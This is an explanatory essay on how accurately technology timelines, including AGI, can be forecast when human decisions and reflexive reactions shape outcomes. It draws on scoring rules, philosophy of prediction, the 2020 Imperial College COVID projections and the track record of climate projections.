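# How accurate forecasts of technology timelines can be when human decisions shape the outcome

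## What a timeline forecast says and how its accuracy is measured

A timeline forecast gives a date, or probabilities over dates, for the arrival of a defined technological milestone. Companies, investors and governments have used such forecasts to plan for computer chips, solar panels, fusion reactors and nuclear weapons, and many of the most disputed ones now concern artificial intelligence (AI). The arrival date depends partly on how hard the technical problem is and partly on what people fund, permit, stop or race to build. Some of those people read the forecasts, so a forecast can be reflexive, meaning that its publication changes the chance that it comes true. Track records are the main evidence of how well anyone can forecast under these conditions, but compiling one requires forecasts definite enough to check and a rule for checking them.

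### One forecast in three forms

Suppose an engineer forecasts at the start of 2027 when the first scheduled passenger flight powered only by hydrogen will take place. The engineer might name a single year, 2037. A fuller forecast would give a median, the date by which the engineer thinks the flight is 50% likely to have happened, and an 80% interval, a range of dates that the engineer thinks is 80% likely to include the actual date. The median might be the start of 2037 and the interval August 2030 to November 2054. The fullest forecast is a curve that gives the probability of arrival by each date, such as 7% by the start of 2030, 19% by 2032, 50% by 2037, 81% by 2047 and 98% by 2077.

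All of these can express the same belief, but some are easier to check than others. The bare year is hard to check because nobody can tell whether 2037 is the likeliest year, the midpoint or a deadline. If the flight takes place in 2041, the forecast could be called close or a miss. Readers tend to call it a miss. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on AI forecasts, academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people hear a date after which they may start complaining. The median and interval commit the engineer to a 10% chance that the flight takes place before August 2030, even odds at 2037, and a 10% chance that it comes after November 2054 or never. If the engineer makes many such forecasts and judges the odds well, one in five should miss its interval. The curve commits the engineer to a probability at every date, including dates that will pass long before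 the flight.

The interval extends about six years before the median and eighteen years after it. Waiting times usually have this right skew, because the flight can be delayed almost without limit but cannot happen in the past. A waiting time is also roughly the work remaining divided by the speed of work, so an error in either one multiplies or divides the estimate. An error of a factor of two turns ten years into five or twenty.

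The engineer's curve is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. For a median wait m and a spread σ on the logarithmic scale, the peak of the curve (the mode) lies at m·e^(−σ²) and the average (the mean) at m·e^(σ²/2). With m = 10 years and σ = 0.8, the three come apart by more than eight years:

| Summary of the curve | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
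|---|---|---|
| Mode | April 2032 | 21% |
| Median | January 2037 | 50% |
| Mean | October 2040 | 66% |

The mode is the single most likely date, but the engineer would bet nearly four to one against arrival by then. A few very late dates make the mean later, and if the engineer allows even a small chance that the flight never happens, the mean becomes infinite while the median barely moves. This is a good reason to quote medians. Published AI forecasts have the same shape. For example, a curve by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which Forethought reproduces, peaks in 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

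### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In an early example, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). It rained half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was under 20%. Rain was more frequent when the stated chance was higher, but the forecaster was overconfident and needed to adjust the probabilities.

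Brier also proposed the score that now carries his name. In its modern form, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out, it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. (Brier's own version ran from 0 to 2, double the modern scale.)

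If a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 70% chance and seven happen, the penalty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for each of those seven and 0.7² = 0.49 for each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. If only four happen, the average rises to 0.33. Of that, 0.3² = 0.09 is a penalty for bad calibration, because the forecaster said 70% and only 40% happened. The remaining 0.24 arises because the forecaster gave all ten milestones the same probability, which did not distinguish the four that happened from the six that did not.

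Scoring by the squared gap also gives forecasters no reason to state a probability they don't believe. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q but states p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Counting "hits" is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely would do best by claiming it is certain.

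A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on how to test experts, compares two calibrated forecasters whose Brier scores are 0 and 1/4. For example, if it rains every other day, a forecaster who always states 50% is calibrated and scores 1/4, while one who predicts each day correctly with certainty is also calibrated but scores 0. They differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated the stated probabilities are. According to the survey *Forecast combinations* (2022), the usual aim is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. An 80% interval can be honest and still give almost no guidance, like the one Forethought's essayist gives for transformative AI, which runs from 3 years to 100.

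For a whole curve of dates, the natural extension is the continuous ranked probability score. It takes the Brier score for "arrival by this date" at every possible cut-off and adds them all up. The result comes out in years, and for a bare year it reduces to the plain error, which allows a direct comparison between the engineer's "2037" and the engineer's curve:

| Flight takes place at the start of | Score of "2037" | Score of the curve |
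|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 5.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 2037 | 0 years | 2.0 years |
| 2047 | 10.0 years | 5.6 years |

The curve adds two years to the engineer's error if the flight happens in 2037, as predicted, but reduces the error by more than two years if the flight comes ten years late.

One milestone is not enough to judge whether a forecaster is calibrated. If the flight takes place in 2031, the engineer who gave it a 19% chance by 2032 may have misjudged badly, or this may be one of the roughly one in five such events that a calibrated forecaster should expect to happen. Ten forecasts are still a small sample. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who states 80% for ten unrelated events will see six or fewer of them happen about 12% of the time, and will look overconfident by chance. Adding more cut-off dates for the same flight does not help, because the date of that one flight determines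 the outcome of every forecast.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AGI is a one-time event, with no resolved forecasts to judge accuracy by. Forecasters can build track records on short-term, well-specified questions, but skill at those may not carry over to a vaguer question asked decades before the event.

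### Milestones that can be checked

AGI is also a poor target for forecasts because people may never agree on whether it has arrived. Sarma and colleagues list definitions that include doing most economically valuable work, matching a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, automating AI research, and changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forethought notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already qualified. A forecaster who had predicted "AGI by 2026" could therefore claim success while a critic claimed failure, even if they agreed about what the machines can do. Such a forecast can't be given a Brier score, because the formula needs an agreed outcome for y.

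Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. When they asked about "full automation of labor", it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year difference as a framing effect, and it is unclear which date a planner should use.

Forethought defends the vague term with a comparison to hikers walking up into a cloud, who can't name the step at which they entered it but still found "inside the cloud" a useful idea when planning their route. That seems right for planning, but it doesn't help with scoring, which happens at the stage when it is unclear whether the term applies. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus address this by writing explicit criteria for when a question resolves. These criteria also narrow the target, which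 Sarma and colleagues think probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

A forecaster also has to choose whether to predict capability, deployment or social effect. A system may exist inside the company that built it well before many people use it, and widespread use may come well before anyone can measure a change in wages or output. In American manufacturing, productivity gains followed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old gaps may not hold for software. The distinction still matters, because a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, as Sarma and colleagues observe.

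A widely used measure of AI capability is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of mostly software-related tasks, not how long an AI can work alone.

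### What precision in physics rests on

People who complain that timeline forecasts are imprecise are often comparing them with predictions in physics, such as the time a pendulum takes to swing. A pendulum of length L completes a small back-and-forth swing in T = 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An experimenter who measures a length of one metre to the nearest millimetre, and takes g as 9.81 ± 0.01 metres per second squared, can predict a swing time of 2.006 seconds with an error of about 0.0014 seconds.

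Several conditions make this possible. The law does not change over time. The experimenter can measure L with a ruler and g by dropping a weight, independently of the swing that the formula predicts. A glass case keeps out draughts, so the system is isolated or nearly isolated. The relative error in T can also be calculated from the errors in L and g, as half the square root of (ΔL/L)² + (Δg/g)².

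The engineer can also roughly calculate the time until the hydrogen flight by dividing the remaining work by the speed, and errors in either carry over into the result. If the engineer is unsure of each by a factor of about 1.8, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.2, which is the spread of the curve above. But nobody can measure the remaining work in advance. The speed depends on budgets that a board or a parliament can change next year, and oil prices, wars and elections can also affect the project.

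Physicists cannot predict chaotic systems as accurately as they predict a pendulum, because tiny errors in the starting state grow fast. Weather is the standard example. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which led to the belief that daily weather is unpredictable beyond about two weeks. At that rate, halving the starting error extends the forecast by only five days. Penn State described a later study, led by Fuqing Zhang, that also put the limit at about two weeks. At the time, reliable daily forecasts reached nine or ten days.

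The two-week limit may not be firm. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 in GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a subset they optimised over 32 days, some skill lasted to day 33. But they found those starting conditions by working backwards from weather that had already happened, and it is not known whether anyone could find them in real time. Two weeks is still a fair estimate of the limit for forecasts that people can use, even in a field where the equations are known and forecasts can be checked every day.

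### Three sources of error

Suppose the hydrogen flight takes place at the start of 2032, five years before the engineer's median. The engineer had assumed 100 units of work at 10 units a year. The technology may have been easier than it looked and needed only 50 units. Or a government may have doubled the budget, which doubled the speed of the work. The speed could also have increased throughout because each advance made the next one quicker, and growth of a little under 30% a year would finish 100 units in five years. The date is the same in each case, but the error comes from an unknown fact about the technology in the first, an unknown human decision in the second, and a wrong model in the third.

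AI forecasts involve uncertainty about both facts and human decisions. Some models of AI timelines start from the computing power of the human brain, which researchers can estimate only to within orders of magnitude. Further research could narrow that uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that current investment trends continue, while granting that tight credit, a public backlash or regulation could end them. Laboratory research cannot establish what a legislature will do, so a forecaster can either put a probability on the decision or issue a conditional forecast, which applies only if a stated assumption holds, such as "no deliberate slowdown".

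Model uncertainty, or doubt about whether the model has the right form, is the easiest kind of uncertainty to leave out. An 80% interval produced by varying the inputs to one formula does not account for it. Comparing rival models helps, but Sarma and colleagues find that single teams or individuals built most of the influential AI timeline models and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the models' results.

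Even with plentiful data, these errors are hard to tell apart. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) improved GraphCast's forecasts in one experiment by correcting only the starting data and in another by correcting only the model. The gains were similar, so the researchers could not tell from them where the original error lay. They made progress by adding a second weather model and accepting a change to the starting data only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' average gains then shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the remaining changes corrected errors in the data rather than compensating for errors in GraphCast. A timeline forecaster usually has one milestone and one outcome, and a correct date may mean only that a wrong guess about the technology and a wrong guess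 about the budget cancelled out.

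## Can forecasts of human affairs be held to the standards of physics?

The engineer forecasting hydrogen flight could not measure the remaining work, and nobody had yet set the budgets that would determine how fast that work went. Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether better methods could overcome such difficulties or whether they are inherent in predicting human affairs. Some of their arguments apply to all such predictions, and others only to forecasts that the people concerned can read.

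### How much precision a subject allows

In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle makes the oldest of these arguments, that the study of ethics and politics cannot be as rigorous as mathematics. Good things sometimes do harm, since wealth has ruined some people and courage has killed others. A claim such as "wealth is good for you" is therefore true only for the most part, and so are any conclusions drawn from it. Aristotle says that an educated person looks for precision "just so far as the nature of the subject allows", and that it is foolish to demand proofs from an orator or to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician.

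Technology forecasts rest on many premises that usually hold. Firms usually keep funding projects that make progress, and regulators usually approve aircraft that pass their tests. But a conclusion that depends on several premises can be less likely to be true than any one of them. If a forecast date depends on five independent premises, each 90% likely, the chance that all five hold is only 59%.

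Aristotle's advice is a good reason not to ask for a date to the month. But he gives no method for finding out how much precision a subject allows, and a lazy forecaster could use his advice to excuse a vague prediction. Someone who predicts hydrogen flight "some time this century" has not shown that a more precise forecast is impossible. We can find out how much precision is possible by comparing past forecasts with events, and the answer may differ between technologies and between short and long lead times.

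### Popper on knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper went much further and claimed to have shown, on logical grounds, that nobody can predict the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against historicism, his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found the laws by which societies develop. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out the argument in Popper's own five steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. So nobody can predict the future course of history, there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and historicism fails. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to lead to mass starvation and could not have known what people would later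 learn about producing food.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper argues that if knowledge really grows, people cannot already have the knowledge they will gain only later. Anyone who could write down in 2027 the design of a fuel tank that engineers will invent in 2035 would already have invented it. That is hard to dispute, but it concerns what the discovery will be, and a timeline forecast is about when it will come. The engineer can think it 50% likely that someone will have built a light enough tank by 2035 without any idea of how it will work.

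An engineer forecasting when an unknown discovery will happen usually relies on the pace of earlier discoveries, which is a worse guide the less the new problem resembles the old ones. Popper's argument therefore applies most strongly to forecasts of milestones that need a new idea. Unknown future knowledge matters less if a milestone only requires existing designs to become larger or cheaper, although an invention could still speed up the work or make it pointless.

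Popper also accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. McDonough suggests that economists could predict growth of 2–3% over the next year from a precisely specified tax cut, which seems to overestimate their abilities. Still, Popper's concession covers conditional forecasts of technology, such as "Hydrogen flight by 2037 if governments keep their present subsidies", which involves no claim about the laws of history.

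### Hayek on facts nobody can collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the main obstacle was missing facts about the present. In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Hayek (1974) argued that the physical sciences had advanced fastest where laws involve few variables. Some physical systems have an enormous number of parts, but physicists can use statistics instead of information about each one. They can predict the pressure of a gas, for example, without following individual molecules. In a market, the result also depends on how the parts are connected, so averages are not enough. Hayek called this "organized complexity", a term he took from the mathematician Warren Weaver. A price depends on what every buyer and seller knows, and no observer can gather all of that.

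Hayek compared the problem to predicting a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. An observer who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find those things out. An observer who knows the rules of various games can still soon tell which one the players are playing and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek called such forecasts pattern predictions, and insisted that they count as science because events can prove them wrong.

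On this view, the date of the first hydrogen flight is like the score of the game. It depends on test results that firms keep secret, on what a finance director thinks of a rival's progress, and on which engineers change jobs. The engineer could still make predictions that have no date but might turn out to be wrong, such as that cargo flights will come before passenger flights, or that one firm's success will bring money to its competitors.

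Hayek thought that theory was a smaller difficulty than data, because a computer could produce the prediction once someone had supplied the facts. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's methodology, argues that it also implies a separate problem with theory, since a model may be too incomplete to yield a full explanation even with all the data. Technology forecasters face both problems. Even if every aircraft maker handed over its budgets and test results, the engineer would have no formula for turning them into a date.

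But Hayek's lecture gives little attention to forecasts that are less precise than an exact number and more precise than a general pattern. Grid operators forecast the next day's electricity demand to within a few per cent, although it depends on millions of people whose plans they do not know. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes a working paper in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies Hayek's 1964 essay on complex phenomena to AI. Sunstein largely agrees with Hayek that data will always be too scarce to predict specific outcomes of complex systems. But he accepts that a powerful AI trained on rich enough data might in principle give an accurate range of probabilities, and that some of these ranges may narrow as AI improves. A timeline forecast with a median and an 80% interval requires only a range of probabilities of this kind.

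### What happened when researchers had rich data

One of Sunstein's examples is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers competed to predict how children's lives would turn out, using unusually good data. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues published the results in 2020. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. The teams received almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction. The organisers gave them the true outcomes for half the families to build their models on, and scored the models on families whose outcomes they had held back.

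The scores, known as R², measure the share of the variation that a model explains. A model that predicts the average for every family scores about 0, and one that is always right scores 1. Among the 160 teams, the best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The typical error of a model that scores 0.2 is only about 11% smaller than that of a model that predicts the average for every family.

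Sunstein describes the models as only slightly better than chance. More tellingly, the organisers' own benchmark, a simple regression on four variables, did almost as well as the best entries. Different methods also tended to fail on the same families, so the errors seem unlikely to come from one team merely missing a better algorithm.

Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed, and reported the results in 2024. They distinguished two kinds of error. The first comes from learning imperfectly from a limited set of cases. The second would remain even if a model made the best possible use of its variables, and can arise because something important happened after the last survey or because the survey didn't cover it. They concluded that unpredictability is to be expected in many tasks like this, even with complex algorithms and large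 datasets.

Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts had reached a similar view of social systems in a 2017 article in *Science*. In their main example, the best models explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread on Twitter, even with large amounts of data on users, content and past success. They also warned that the same data can look more or less predictable depending on what researchers choose to predict and how they score the predictions.

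Neither project measures the error in forecasts of technology dates. Both tried to predict individual cases, a family or a post, whereas a technology depends on thousands of people whose quirks may partly cancel out. But a handful of decisions, such as one firm's choice to abandon its hydrogen programme, can move the date by years, and the effects of so few decisions do not average out. The Fragile Families teams also had thousands of known outcomes to learn from, while a forecaster of hydrogen flight has none.

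### Lucas on relations that break when policy changes

A relation that has held for decades may fail when a government tries to use it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The equations in those models summarised how people had behaved given the policies they expected at the time. A new policy changes what people expect, and so what they do. The old equations can therefore mispredict the new policy's effects.

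Lucas's best-known example is the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment falls half a point below its normal rate for every point that inflation exceeds expectations. While everyone expects 2%, a government that raises inflation to 6% lowers unemployment by two points, and this gain looks permanent on a chart of past data, which leaves out expectations. But once workers and firms expect 6%, inflation no longer surprises them and unemployment returns to its normal rate.

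A technology forecaster could make the same mistake with subsidies. If firms rushed to invest during past tax credits because they thought the credits would soon expire, a forecaster who relies on data from those years will overestimate the effect of a permanent credit and predict too early a date.

Lucas accepted that models fitted to past data could forecast well over short periods, but he objected to using them to judge new policies. Forecasters can still rely on physical facts that do not depend on investors' expectations, such as the energy in a kilogram of hydrogen. Where expectations do matter, the critique favours conditional forecasts. A trend in research spending is a better guide to when a technology will arrive if policy continues as before than if there is a ban or a crash programme, unless the forecaster also models how people's expectations would change.

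### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Governments can change expectations, and so can forecasters when they publish. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats this problem as central to the Lucas critique and traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory. In 1928 Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that his reason was that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the result.

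People's reactions to a forecast can make it come true or make it fail. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his imaginary example, a bank fails because depositors who believe it will fail rush to withdraw their money. A forecast that a road will be clear can prove wrong because drivers who hear it switch to that road and fill it. McDonough suggests that Marx's forecast of revolution may also have defeated itself, because capitalists could read Marx and change their practices.

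A single technology forecast can both help and hinder its own fulfilment. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic AI forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up development, but can also provoke regulation. Chip makers treated Moore's law, a forecast of how fast chips would improve, as a target. When such a forecast comes true, it is hard to tell how much credit the forecaster deserves. The philosopher Matthew Kopec argues that reflexive predictions, which influence whether they come true, are seriously difficult to use as evidence for or against a theory.

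### How a published forecast can still come true

Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for prices, and Herbert Simon showed for elections, that a public forecast can change the outcome and still be correct, provided the forecaster allows for the reaction in advance.

To see how this works for a technology date, let F be the published lead time and g(F) the actual lead time that follows when people react to F. The forecast is self-consistent if F = g(F). Suppose that a longer published wait puts off investors, so that

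g(F) = 2 + 0.5F

with both measured in years. A forecast of 6 years leads to an actual wait of 5, and a forecast of 2 years leads to a wait of 3. Setting F = 2 + 0.5F gives 0.5F = 2, so F = 4. If the forecaster publishes 4 years, the technology arrives in 4 years.

The forecaster could also find this answer by trial and error. Ignoring the time each revision takes, a forecaster who starts at 6 and always moves to the latest result will publish 5, 4.5, 4.25 and so on, halving the error each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general condition under which such repeated revision converges. Here, it is enough that a one-year change in the forecast always moves the outcome by no more than some fixed fraction of a year. If short forecasts alarmed regulators so much that g(F) = 10 − 1.5F, a forecast of 4 years would still be self-consistent, but a forecaster who started at 5 would get 2.5, then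 6.25, then 0.625, each further from 4 than the last.

Simon's problem was that an election forecast may draw voters towards the leading candidate or away from them. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for a race that tightens when a forecast sounds too certain. If a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning with no forecast, and the forecaster publishes a probability p, the chance becomes

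0.5s + 0.9(1 − s), where s = 4(p − 0.5)².

The candidate has a 90% chance of winning if the forecast stays private. Publishing a forecast of 90% lowers that chance to 64%, perhaps because supporters stay at home. Publishing 78% results in a chance of 78%, so 78% is the correct public forecast.

The 1954 proofs require the outcome to stay within a bounded range and to change continuously with the forecast, without jumps. Suppose all lead times, forecast and actual, lie between 0 and 10 years. If the forecaster publishes 0, the actual wait cannot be shorter than the forecast, and if the forecaster publishes 10, it cannot be longer. The gap between the actual and forecast waits, g(F) − F, is therefore zero or above when F is 0 and zero or below when F is 10. Because the gap changes continuously, it must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is self-consistent.

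More than one forecast may prove accurate once people react to it. Suppose investors fund a project fully if the published forecast is 5 years or less, so that it takes 3 years, and leave it to a few enthusiasts if the forecast is 10 years or more, so that it takes 12. Between those thresholds, the actual wait rises steadily from 3 to 12 years. Forecasts of 3 and 12 years would then both be right. (A forecast of 7.5 years would also be right, but after any small error, revisions would move away from it.) Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of these forecasts over another, though the choice might matter a great deal to society.

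Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, raises a practical objection to the 1954 results. To find the self-consistent forecast, the forecaster must know exactly how people will respond to it, including how far they will believe it, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone discovering it. In Palacio-Vera's own model, whether a public forecast can be correct depends largely on whether people copy each other. If enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people will believe it. If everyone copies others, as in a bank run, a fully believed forecast can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible.

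Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when there is uncertainty about the economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had therefore shown only that correct public forecasts are possible, not that forecasters can usually make one.

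### When governments act at a threshold

Governments often respond in jumps, as when a parliament passes or rejects a law or a regulator grants or refuses a licence. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's objection that the smooth responses assumed in the 1954 proofs are unrealistic, so the results rarely apply.

Suppose a technology will arrive in 2 years unless governments intervene, which would delay it to 8. If they intervene when the published forecast is under 3 years, but not when it is 3 or more, no single published date can come true. Any forecast under 3 years leads to arrival in 8, and any other leads to arrival in 2. The least inaccurate forecast to publish is 3 years, which is wrong by one year. A private forecast of 2 years would be correct if governments do nothing when they hear no forecast.

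Publishing a probability can help. Let p be the published probability that the technology will arrive within 3 years, and suppose the chance that governments intervene is also p. This is reasonable if governments act once the published probability reaches a fixed level, and the forecaster thinks every level from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Intervention prevents early arrival, so the chance of arrival within 3 years is 1 − p. The forecast matches this chance when p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.5. The forecaster should therefore publish a 50% chance of arrival in 2 years and a 50% chance of arrival in 8.

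The same reasoning works for any response that varies continuously with p. If q(p) is the chance of intervention, the chance of early arrival is 1 − q(p), which lies between 0 and 1, so the argument about crossing zero applies again. Without a continuous response, even a probabilistic forecast may have no solution. If everyone knows that governments will act as soon as p reaches 30%, any forecast below 30% makes early arrival certain and any forecast of 30% or more makes it impossible.

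Perdomo shows that even then, forecasters can pass many tests of calibration by choosing their forecasts partly at random. Over many similar cases, a forecaster could publish 29% three times in ten and 31% seven times in ten. Governments would act only on the 31% forecasts, so early arrival would follow in three cases out of ten. The forecasts would look well calibrated to a reader who grouped them as "about 30%", even though early arrival always followed 29% and never followed 31%. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The method for finding such forecasts relies on repeated cases, and someone forecasting the first hydrogen flight has only one.

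Reflexivity also weakens the incentive for honesty that the Brier score normally provides. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, but publishing a forecast moves that chance 80% of the way towards the published number, as in the other response formula in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. An honest forecaster who publishes 50% leaves the chance at 50% and expects a score of 0.25. A forecaster who publishes 100% raises the chance to 90% and expects a score of only 0.10. Publishing 0% does equally well, because it lowers the chance to 10%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A company that announces a launch date and then spends whatever it takes to meet it improves its forecasting record by steering.

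### The Imperial College projections of March 2020

Perhaps the most famous self-defeating forecast of recent years concerned COVID-19. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no control measures and people did not change their behaviour. In this scenario, which the researchers called unlikely, the virus would infect about 81% of the population, and they assumed it would kill about 0.9% of those infected. They also estimated that isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping older people apart from others might halve the deaths, and that stricter measures could reduce them much further.

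A week later the British government announced a national lockdown. Many people credited the projections with a large part in that decision, although ministers were also watching hospitals fill up in Italy. By the end of August, roughly 41,000 people in the United Kingdom had died within 28 days of a positive test, according to official figures. Critics who had read the 510,000 as a prediction compared the two numbers and called the model a failure.

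Read that way, the forecast was self-defeating, since publishing it helped bring about the measures that stopped it from coming true. But the forecast was conditional, and its condition never held, so we can't tell from the death count whether it was right or wrong. The gap between 510,000 and 41,000 might be due to the lockdown, people's own caution or an overestimate of how deadly the virus was. A fairer test would be to run the original model with the restrictions and behaviour that actually occurred, then compare the result with the recorded deaths.

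## Climate projections: tested physics driven by human emissions

Climate scientists have tested their models in roughly the way the Imperial College projections needed to be tested. They took old projections of global warming, adjusted for the difference between assumed and actual emissions, and checked whether the physics gave the right temperature. Global warming is a useful comparison for technology because human decisions drive it and well-tested equations describe much of how the climate responds.

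### From emissions to temperature

A projection starts with a scenario, an assumed course of human decisions about energy, land and climate policy. Researchers use economic models to turn the scenario into yearly emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) and other gases. Plants, soils and oceans take up roughly half of the CO2, and the rest builds up in the air. The extra gas traps heat. Scientists call the resulting change in the planet's energy budget the forcing, and measure it in watts per square metre. If CO2 rises from a concentration C₀ to C, the forcing is approximately

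F = 5.35 ln(C/C₀),

which comes to 3.7 watts per square metre for a doubling.

Climate models calculate temperature from forcing by dividing the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and solving equations for the movement of air, water and heat. Clouds are smaller than a grid cell, so modellers approximate them and adjust some of the approximations to fit past observations. A rough calculation can replace the whole model with a single number, the transient climate response, which is the warming reached by the time a gradual rise has doubled the CO2 in the air. The best estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, is 1.8°C.

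Suppose CO2 rises from 425 parts per million, about today's level, to 500. The forcing is 5.35 × ln(500/425) = 0.87 watts per square metre, and the extra warming is 1.8 × 0.87/3.7, or about 0.4°C. People would have to emit roughly 1,200 billion tonnes of CO2 to cause that rise. This would take 30 years at 40 billion tonnes a year, which is close to the present rate, and about 60 years at half that rate. Physics determines roughly how much those emissions warm the planet, but the date depends on how fast people emit them.

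### Why scientists call it a projection

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, describe a projection as a prediction conditional on a particular forcing scenario, such as "if people emit this much, the world will warm by about that much". They argue that nobody should expect climate modellers to foresee emissions, which depend on population, technology and economic growth.

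An ordinary prediction is unconditional. In November 2026, for example, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated in *State of the climate* (2026) that 2026 had a 67% chance of beating 2024 as the warmest year on record, and that 2027 had a 96% chance of setting a new record. He did not need an emissions scenario, because a few months of emissions barely change the temperature.

The researchers who design the scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment decline to say how likely each one is. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) require only that every scenario be plausible, which they admit is a subjective judgement. They expect people to consider their "High" scenario less likely than the middle ones because its emissions are "as high as plausible". Other researchers have published probabilities for future emissions, but Van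 Vuuren and colleagues say these rest on choices that few others in the field share.

### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather and colleagues looked for every projection published before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and future CO2 levels. They found 14, in 11 papers. The earliest were three from 1970, by Syukuro Manabe, J. Murray Mitchell and George Benton, and the latest was by Manabe and Ronald Stouffer, from 1993. The others included a 1977 projection by the economist William Nordhaus and five by James Hansen's group at NASA. The researchers added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, of 1990, 1995 and 2001, for a total of 17. They left the 2007 report out of the main count because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

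They compared each projection with the temperatures recorded after its publication, up to 2017 or the end of the model run. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the gap between projected and observed warming included zero. They then repeated the comparison using warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as an implied transient response:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature)/(change in forcing).

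If a modeller assumed too much methane but had the physics right, the projected warming and forcing would both be too high, but their ratio would still be about right.

| | Warming as published | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observations | 10 | 14 |
| Too much warming | 4 | 2 |
| Too little warming | 3 | 1 |
| Average skill score | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A skill score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score of 0 means the projection did no better than assuming no warming. An average of 0.69 is impressive because when the earliest of these projections appeared, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so anyone extending the recent trend would have wrongly predicted further cooling.

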